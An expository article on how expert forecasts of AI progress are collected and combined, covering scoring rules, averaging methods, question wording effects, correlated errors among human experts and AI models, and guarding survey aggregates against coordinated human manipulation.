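# Combining Expert Forecasts of AI Progress and Protecting Them from Coordinated Manipulation

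## How forecasts of AI progress are collected, and who has reason to move them

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, or of when they will reach a stated level of ability. Experts disagree widely about these questions, and nobody can check the long-range answers for years, so governments, companies and researchers tend to look at many forecasts at once. An organiser collects the individual forecasts and combines them by a stated rule, such as taking the average or the median (the middle value), into a single forecast called the aggregate.

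Combined forecasts are well regarded because individual errors partly cancel. They cancel less well when the forecasters have all read the same reports and make the same mistakes. A second problem is that a participant who cares about the published number, beyond any reward for accuracy, has some reason to give a date earlier or later than the one they believe. How much either problem matters depends on who answers, what they gain from it and how the organiser combines the answers into the published number.

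### Probability forecasts and timelines

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen, such as an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Ideally it gives, for every year, the probability that AI will have reached that level by then. This probability cannot fall over time, so someone who gives 10% by 2030 cannot give 8% by 2035. Few people have a probability in mind for every year, so organisers ask for two or three points, sometimes fit a smooth curve through them, and usually publish the year in which the probability reaches 50%. Readers who see only that year cannot tell how wide the range of likely dates is, and it often spans decades.

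### Five sources of collective forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best-known survey that draws a fresh set of respondents for each run. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited, answered the 2023 run in October of that year. The team wrote to every recent author it could reach from six leading AI publication venues, and it paid respondents about $50 whatever they answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The team asked respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and published a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continued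 without disruption.

A panel avoids that staleness by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with a survey roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three surveys, drawn from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy institutes. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, and members of the public $8 a survey. It also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. It publishes each group's median answer, the spread around it and a summary of the reasons people gave.

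The Forecasting Research Institute put a timeline question to the panel in April and May 2026. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FRI defined as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So 2050 is not the year in which experts give AGI even odds. Multiplying through by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is only approximate,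 since medians of separate answers need not multiply.)

In a tournament, participants compete on a fixed set of questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy, because FRI wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on the 38 questions that have resolved, meaning that FRI has determined their outcomes by a stated rule. Both groups underestimated AI progress on those questions. One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and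 domain experts 9%.

Metaculus is an open platform, where anyone can register and forecast. Participants compete for places on public leaderboards and, in some tournaments, for prize money. They can revise their forecasts as often as they like, and the site shows everyone the current aggregate. In late October 2026, its aggregate forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters. AI agents now forecast on such platforms too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in summer 2026.

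The Metaculus date and LEAP's 2050 are about twenty years apart. Part of the gap must come from the definitions, since the two questions describe different systems and LEAP's year is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Part may also come from differences in who answers, but we can't tell from the two dates alone how much each factor contributes.

A prediction market produces a forecast through trading. In the simplest kind, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying at 50 cents, and such purchases push the price up. People read the price as a probability, so the market provides a continuously updated aggregate forecast, and traders earn money only by being closer to the truth than the price was. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how these markets grew within a year from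 an obscure hobby into an industry worth billions of dollars, with AI forecasters among the traders on Kalshi and Polymarket. Many AI questions trade on much smaller markets. In late 2025, a play-money market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, borrowed its question from LEAP. Traders there gave a 38% chance to a share between 5% and 10%, the range that contains the LEAP experts' median of 8%.

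### How a score can reward honesty

Apart from ESPAI, all of these sources reward accuracy in some way. For probability forecasts the standard tool is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and which LEAP uses. Let r be the reported probability and let o equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (r − o)²

and a lower score is better. Take a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and wonders whether to report 70% or to exaggerate to 90%. Their expected scores are:

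Report 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Report 90%: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

The honest report does better in this example, and the same is true for any true belief p. If the forecaster reports r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. A payment rule under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs is called a proper scoring rule.

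The same formula shows that the protection is weak against small distortions, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. If an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the score, exaggerating by 20 percentage points costs the forecaster $4 on average, and exaggerating by 5 points costs 25 cents.

Timelines need a different scoring rule, because the answer is a year or a quantity at a given percentile. As Murphy and colleagues explain, LEAP scores these answers with a lopsided penalty. At the 25th percentile, overestimating by one unit is penalized three times as heavily as underestimating by one unit. A forecaster who reports their true 25th percentile expects the outcome to fall below it a quarter of the time and above it three quarters of the time, so the expected penalties balance and the forecaster gains nothing by moving the answer either way.

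These results assume that payment rises linearly with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts, and groups of forecasters have further options. The results also assume that forecasters care only about the payment, which is a strong assumption for AI timelines.

### Who uses the forecasts, and who might gain

Murphy and colleagues invited the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US policy institute, surveyed 350 experts in 2026. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with FRI to question 8 experts and 10 superforecasters for help interpreting its measurements of how far AI can automate AI research. Investors read these forecasts too. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* used one survey of economists, AI specialists and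 superforecasters to judge whether productivity gains from AI could justify lower interest rates.

A forecaster has an outside stake if they gain anything from the aggregate forecast itself, apart from the reward for accuracy. Such stakes can favor short or long AI timelines, sometimes for the same person. A company raising money benefits if investors expect powerful AI soon, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may come with "at least one eye on marketing". The same company might prefer a longer timeline when a legislature is considering strict rules. Campaigners for regulation can use short timelines to argue for urgency. They can also cite findings such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), in which experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm more likely than not by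 2050. Campaigners against regulation can use long timelines to argue that rules are premature, or short ones to argue that a rival country will get there first. Investors gain from whichever forecast raises the price of what they already hold. Researchers seeking funds have a better case for studying the control of very advanced AI if it is near, and for studying the harms of present systems if it is far off.

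Survey organisers also have funders. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in AI risk, supported both ESPAI and LEAP. AI Impacts argues that there is little incentive to please anybody because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. This is reasonable, though AI Impacts is itself the organiser of ESPAI.

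None of this shows that anyone misreports. People who believe that powerful AI is close are more likely to go and work on it, so honest forecasts would correlate with employer to some extent anyway. Klement on Investing partly attributed the AI experts' higher expectations for economic growth to "talking your own book", but the survey cannot distinguish that from sincere optimism. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between industry staff, economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, which is some evidence that employers do not strongly influence forecasts. A motive to exaggerate also does not make a forecast wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had underestimated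 progress.

### Six ways an aggregate can move

Suppose a panel's median year for AGI was 2040 last month and is 2035 this month. Any of six things could have caused the change, and the published median would be the same in each case.

1. Honest response to news. Participants learn something relevant and change their minds. While LEAP's spring 2026 survey was open, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, on METR's measure, went from 1.5 hours to just over three. A panellist who answered after that had good reason to give a higher number than one who answered in April.

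2. Copying others. Participants move towards figures they have seen other people give, without new evidence of their own. This can be sensible, since the others may know something, but the aggregate then counts one person's reasoning several times.

3. One person's strategic report. A participant reports something other than their belief in order to move the aggregate. Murphy and colleagues mention a milder problem, respondents who use a survey to express what they would prefer to happen.

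4. A coordinated shift. Several participants agree to report something other than their beliefs. One false answer barely moves the median of 300, whereas an agreed block of them may move it noticeably.

5. Changing who takes part. Everybody answers honestly, but different people answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, raises the possibility that expert surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In LEAP, 14% of the people invited had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, against 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies went the other way, from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this and the main results hardly changed.

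6. Changing the measured outcome. Beliefs and participants stay as they were, and somebody alters the question, the rule for resolving it or the thing it measures. ESPAI shows how much wording can matter: when Grace and colleagues asked about machines taking over every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that gaming of resolution criteria is a constant nuisance on markets and platforms.

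The ESPAI and LEAP teams describe no coordinated attempt to shift their forecasts. The closest cases AI Impacts describes concern participation. A handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received their invitations. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Twelve did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention going to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. These people seem to have acted individually and with opposing aims. Still, the lack of a recorded case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. The two teams describe checks for unrepresentative samples and careless answers, which would be unlikely to catch fifty genuine experts who had quietly agreed to add ten years to their forecasts.

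## What each way of combining forecasts does to the answer

An organiser can change an aggregate forecast just by choosing how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance that AI will pass some milestone within ten years at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Depending on the rule, the aggregate could be 35%, 30%, 21% or 20%, and there is a reasonable case for each.

### Four rules for combining probabilities

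The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (5% + 10% + 20% + 50% + 90%) / 5 = 35%

This is the correct probability if one of the five experts is right and nobody has any idea which. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the experts' scores. If AI passes the milestone, the experts score 0.52 on average and the mean scores 0.42. If it doesn't, they score 0.22 on average and the mean scores 0.12. The improvement is 0.10 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). So the more the experts disagree, the more an organiser gains by averaging instead of picking one of them at random.

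The median is the middle forecast, here 20%. With an even number of forecasts, it is usually the average of the middle two. A typing error or a wild guess has little effect on it. If the highest expert said 99.9% instead of 90%, the median would still be 20%. A few people would also struggle to move it far by lying. But a well-founded extreme view has no more effect than a wild guess. Unlike the mean, the median can also score worse than the experts do on average. If AI passes the milestone, the median scores 0.64, which is worse than the experts' average of 0.52.

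For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A 20% chance becomes odds of 1/4. The organiser then multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five experts' odds are 1/19, 1/9, 1/4, 1 and 9. Their product is 1/76, and the fifth root of 1/76 is about 0.42. Odds of 0.42 correspond to a probability of 0.42 / 1.42, or about 30%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log odds) gives the same result.

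The case for the geometric mean of odds is that it responds to differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that these differences hardly affect the ordinary mean. If the lowest of the five experts had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean would fall only from 35% to 34%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 30% to 16%. The larger drop is an improvement if the expert has good grounds for 0.1%, but a mistake if the expert is merely overconfident. Worse, a single answer of 0% makes the aggregate 0%, unless another expert says 100%, in which case the formula is undefined.

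Extremizing is a further step, in which the organiser moves a pooled forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor a greater than 1:

extremized log odds = a × pooled log odds

The logarithm of the five experts' pooled odds is −0.87. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives −1.30, which corresponds to odds of 0.27 and a probability of about 21%.

When forecasters have different evidence, averaging their forecasts does not add that evidence together. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it. One positive result raises a patient's probability to about 1%. If two doctors each run a different test of this quality and both results are positive, each doctor reports 1%, so the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 1%. If the tests are independent,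 the correct answer is about 9%, because the second result multiplies the odds by ten again.

The correct answer here is closer to 50% than either doctor's report, so moving away from 50% would be a mistake. The organiser has to move away from the prior instead, meaning the probability before anyone saw the evidence:

extremized log odds = prior log odds + a × (pooled log odds − prior log odds)

With a prior of 0.1% and a = 2, this gives the correct 9%. Moving away from 50% by the same factor gives 0.01%.

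The choice matters for the five experts too. Extremizing their 30% by a factor of 1.5 gives 21% if the organiser moves it away from 50%, and 45% if away from a prior of 10%. People can reasonably disagree about the prior for an unprecedented AI milestone, and about the factor, which should depend on how much evidence the experts share. If both doctors had looked at the same test result, the correct answer would have been 1%, with no extremizing.

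### From a few answers to a timeline

Experts usually give only two or three points on a timeline, so the organiser has to fit a curve to each expert's answers before combining them. Suppose the organiser assumes that, for each of the five experts, the yearly chance of success stays the same from year to year until AI passes the milestone. The curve for the expert who gave 5% within ten years then reaches 50% after 135 years. The other four curves reach 50% after 66, 31, 10 and 3 years.

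Averaging these five dates puts the 50% point 49 years away. Averaging the same five experts' probabilities for each year instead produces a curve that reaches 50% after 22 to 23 years.

Averaging dates gives a later answer than averaging probabilities because dates have no upper limit, so one very late date can dominate the average, while no probability can exceed 100%. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Their median answer was 70 years, but the mean, by Adamczewski's calculation, was about 784,000 years.

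The median gives 31 years whether the organiser applies it to dates or to probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that the two methods always agree but had no proof. They do agree when the number of experts is odd and each expert's curve rises steadily. The median probability for a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the experts give at least 50% for that year, which is also when the median date is that year or earlier.

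The choice of curve could matter too. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but generally not all three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. One of them gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. A gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent somebody who thinks AI may never reach the milestone.

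When Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data with curves that pass through all three answers, the aggregate barely changed.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

ESPAI randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same questions, so differences between the versions do not come from differences between the people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the question about every task and 774 answered the one about every occupation. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

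Slow adoption by employers should not explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Readers can easily miss this instruction. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, describes the occupations date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupations question, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give later dates, though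 the survey can't separate this from the other explanations.

The team also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations (fixed years). For all tasks, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put the 50% chance at 20 years. The median respondent given fixed years put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and reached 50% at 40 years. After fitting and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from fixed probabilities and 34 from fixed years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The published 2047 combines both halves.

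Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) found the same effect in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. Questions with fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter than questions with fixed years.

Some changes of wording matter much less than the one behind the 69-year gap. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives results for three versions of a question about whether AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, which is still a noticeable difference, and the means ranged from 14% to 19%.

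### The 2023 survey under different rules

Adamczewski's reanalysis brings these choices together. Unlike the published analysis, it combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, takes the median instead of the mean, fits more flexible curves, and shows how widely individual experts differ. The table gives the year in which each aggregate reaches a stated probability.

| Question and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
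|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table has 2110 for even odds on occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski sums up the combined result by saying that the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. No expert answered for those two years, so "the median expert" is shorthand for a calculation. The summary also leaves out a great deal of disagreement. For 2048, a quarter of the experts were below 1% and another quarter were above 60%.

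Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 seems to come from mixing the two wordings, since Adamczewski's settings and the published ones give very similar 50% dates within each wording. The choice between mean and median matters more at the ends of the curve. In every case that Adamczewski plotted, the median started below the mean and later rose above it, so the median produces a steeper, more confident timeline. This is why the combined median can reach 80% in 2103, earlier than either published curve.

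The extra confidence may not be justified. On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The median then depends mostly on which cluster is slightly bigger, and a few people switching clusters could move it a long way. The mean would at least reflect the split. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it conveniently gives the same answer whether it is applied to dates or to probabilities.

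The geometric mean of odds did not work as an alternative. For nearly every year, some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100%, so the combined result was too. An organiser can prevent this by capping extreme answers, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1%, but then the choice of cap largely determines the result. The ordinary mean gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds with caps at 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers those caps extreme, given that the survey itself asked people for dates at 10% and 90%.

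Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing both dates does not stop the earlier one from getting more attention.

A newer edition of ESPAI has superseded these figures. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 50% date moved to 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The two wordings still produce dates 56 years apart, and the answers are about two years old.

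Both dates did move earlier, however, and comparisons like this are more reliable than either date alone, because odd wording matters much less when it is the same each time. The drop between 2022 and 2023 also holds under a stricter comparison. Even using only the fixed-years answers from 2023, the point at which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

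### Fixing the wording and the rule in advance

The same 2023 answers could have produced a headline date of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question wording and the rule for combining answers. Without falsifying anything, someone could have published an early date by using the tasks question with fixed probabilities, or a late one by using the occupations question. Whoever chooses the wording and the rule therefore has more influence over the headline than almost any respondent, and can use that influence most freely if they choose after the answers are in.

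The remedy is to publish the exact questions, the curve-fitting method, the combining rule and the intended headline result before collecting any answers. Zhang and colleagues published a plan to average the probabilities for each year, but later switched to taking medians of the numbers that define each fitted curve, citing evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts. They disclosed the change and also ran the planned analysis. The new rule gave a steeper curve, but both rules put the 50% point close to 2060, so readers could see that the switch had not produced the headline result.

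Organisers who commit to a rule in advance also commit to its flaws, which can go unnoticed for years, as happened with the badly fitting gamma curves. They can limit the damage by keeping the planned result as the headline, showing the alternatives next to it, and releasing the individual answers. AI Impacts released the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, so anyone who dislikes its rule can apply another one. Nobody can change the wording afterwards, because the respondents have already answered the question. Organisers who are unsure about the wording can randomly assign respondents to different versions, as ESPAI does, but they should decide beforehand how much weight each version gets in the headline result.

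## Why many experts may count as only a few

An organiser who fixes the wording and the combining rule in advance can still publish a badly wrong forecast if the experts all make the same mistake. Averaging cannot cancel an error that everyone shares, so a panel of 300 experts can count as far fewer than 300 independent opinions.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts each forecast the year in which AI will pass some milestone. Split each expert's error into a part c that all of them share and a part u that is their own:

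error of expert i = c + uᵢ

Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error. The error correlation r is the fraction of that variance that comes from the shared part, so c has variance rσ² and each u has variance (1 − r)σ². The individual parts are unrelated to each other, so averaging n forecasts divides their variance by n. It does nothing to the shared part:

variance of the average's error = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

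The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which describes the resulting upper limits as "remarkably low". The table shows how low they are.

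| Experts on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

For any positive r, the effective number never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.1, an organiser with 300 experts who recruits another 2,700 gains about a quarter of an independent expert. Finding 300 people whose errors correlate at 0.05 instead would raise the effective number from about 10 to about 19.

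A shared error moves all the answers together and leaves the spread between them unchanged, so the problem can't be detected from the answers alone. Say each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 years and r is 0.3. The 300 answers would then have a standard deviation of about 8.4 years. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, would put the standard error of their mean at about half a year, but the true figure is about 5.5 years.

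Measuring r requires comparing forecasts with outcomes on many questions, and the long-range questions about AI have no outcomes yet. So nobody knows r for AI timelines, and 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations. The formula also simplifies by assuming that all the experts are equally good, that every pair has the same error correlation and that the organiser takes the mean. It leaves out any constant bias. If experts' forecasts are always ten years too late, their average will also be ten years too late, however many experts there are.

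### Evidence, reasoning and deference

Experts can make similar errors because they rely on the same evidence. Many people who forecast AI progress have seen METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and if those measurements overstated progress, everyone who relied on them would tend to forecast too early a date. Experts who use different evidence can also make similar errors if that evidence is correlated. For example, a forecaster who follows benchmark scores and one who follows AI companies' revenue may both see their figures rise when a strong model comes out. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled experts who weigh several pieces of evidence, and found that the correlation between the pieces was central to how much the experts agreed.

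Experts may also reason the same way. Two people with different data could both extend a recent trend in a straight line, perhaps because they had the same training, and both would miss a slowdown. Or experts may adopt one another's numbers without checking the arguments for them.

The remedy depends on which of these causes is present. Collecting each expert's forecast before showing them the others prevents new deference, but it doesn't give anyone new evidence. Recruiting people from other fields may bring in other ways of reasoning, though they may well have read the same reports. An organiser who knows which evidence the experts share can try to correct for the overlap mathematically.

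Broomell and Budescu cite examples of strong agreement. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Studies in sports forecasting, economics and medicine found correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. Putting these numbers straight into the formula would be a mistake, because they compare people's judgments and not necessarily their errors. Two good weather forecasters both predict warmth in July and cold in January, so their forecasts correlate strongly even if their errors are uncorrelated.

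### Cascades and social influence

Deference can waste most of the information in a group even when everybody behaves sensibly. Suppose panellists announce in turn whether AI will pass a milestone by 2035. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three. The first two follow their own evidence and say yes. The third person's evidence points to no, but two pieces of evidence for yes outweigh one for no, so the third person also says yes. The fourth learns nothing from that answer and is in the same position, as is everyone after. Economists call this an information cascade. Even if 300 panellists say yes, their answers contain only the first two people's evidence.

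If people follow their own evidence whenever the other evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade in this example settles on the wrong answer one time in five. A majority vote of 300 people who answered privately would almost never be wrong.

The cascade happens only because people see just the yes-or-no answers of those before them. If the panellists had announced exact probabilities or explained their evidence, each later person could have combined the earlier evidence with their own. This is a reason to ask for probabilities and, as LEAP does, to publish people's rationales alongside the median.

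Experiments on social influence use milder exposure, in which people answer alone, see what others said and then revise. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everybody's answers or nothing.

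Seeing other answers made the students' estimates much more alike without making the group significantly more accurate. The students also became more confident. Because the estimates had bunched together, the truth more often lay near the edge of their range or outside it. The group's error fell slightly in some conditions, so the main harm was to anyone who took the narrow spread as a sign that the group knew the answer.

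Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found conditions under which influence does help, in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online (Becker, 2018, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*) and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a plate of food. In some groups of 40, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' answers. In others, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest.

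In the equal groups, the spread of estimates fell by 43% over two revisions, about as much as one would expect from the Zurich result. But the error of the group's mean also fell by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. This seems to be because people who started close to the truth changed their answers less, and so pulled the others towards them. The groups with a central person did not reliably improve. Their mean got better when that person's first answer pulled it towards the truth, and worse when it pulled the other way.

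Equal influence is not always best, either. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 participants. When the first estimates included a few enormous ones, groups did better if influence was concentrated, because a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one of them. Concentrated influence did harm when the estimates were more evenly distributed. AI forecasts given as a number of years do include enormous ones, but an organiser can get much of the same protection by taking the median.

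I would expect the benefit that Becker and colleagues found to carry over to AI timelines only in part.

It depends on accurate forecasters keeping their estimates, and forecasters have few ways to check whether their own date for AGI is a good one.

### Whom people defer to on AI timelines

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most people's timelines come from the same ten or so people. Forum users might then treat each repetition as new evidence and become too confident. If thirty experts copied each of ten independent people, the average correlation between the 300 experts' errors would be about 0.1, and the panel would be worth exactly ten independent experts.

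The post linked to a survey about whom people deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one users of the forum and of LessWrong, a related discussion site, responded. Anyone could take part, and people already interested in deference were probably the most likely to respond. Respondents weren't asked why they trusted the people they named. The results are a useful record of one community in 2022, but they don't show how common deference was among AI forecasters generally, let alone among those who answer ESPAI or LEAP today. More recent evidence seems to be mostly anecdotal.

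Self-reports may also miss much deference. One commenter on the post pointed out that people can believe a technical argument persuaded them when they accepted it because of who made it.

### Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

Forecasters can now defer to AI systems as well as to each other, and AI agents compete on forecasting platforms. If the main language models make similar errors, consulting several of them adds little information.

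Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of pairs of models. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

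This figure does not show that the models think alike. Every error contains the same outcome, and that alone makes the errors correlate. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and toss separate coins, reporting 30% for heads and 70% for tails, on questions of which half resolve yes. Their forecasts are unrelated. But both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors correlate strongly:

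error correlation = variance of outcome / (variance of outcome + variance of forecast) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

The coin-tossers' errors are more correlated than the models' errors. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is still a fair guide to how little averaging the three models would improve the Brier score, since averaging the coin-tossers barely helps either. But it reflects both mistakes that the models share and events that none of them could have foreseen. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which is valid only if the human figures were calculated the same way on similar questions.

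Other results from the same data are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd also had a much better Brier score (0.084, against 0.16 to 0.18 for the models), so many of the outcomes were fairly predictable. However, the crowd could follow the news, while the models saw only the question and its background.

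Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasts. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' by February 2023. They had also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no detectable effect from the models. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Nobody on Metaculus could have consulted these models at the time, because their developers had not yet released them. And because Metaculus publishes a median, a minority who copied a chatbot might not have moved it visibly.

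Newer models also produce similar forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best team used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, even though Grok was only third best on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could replace it.

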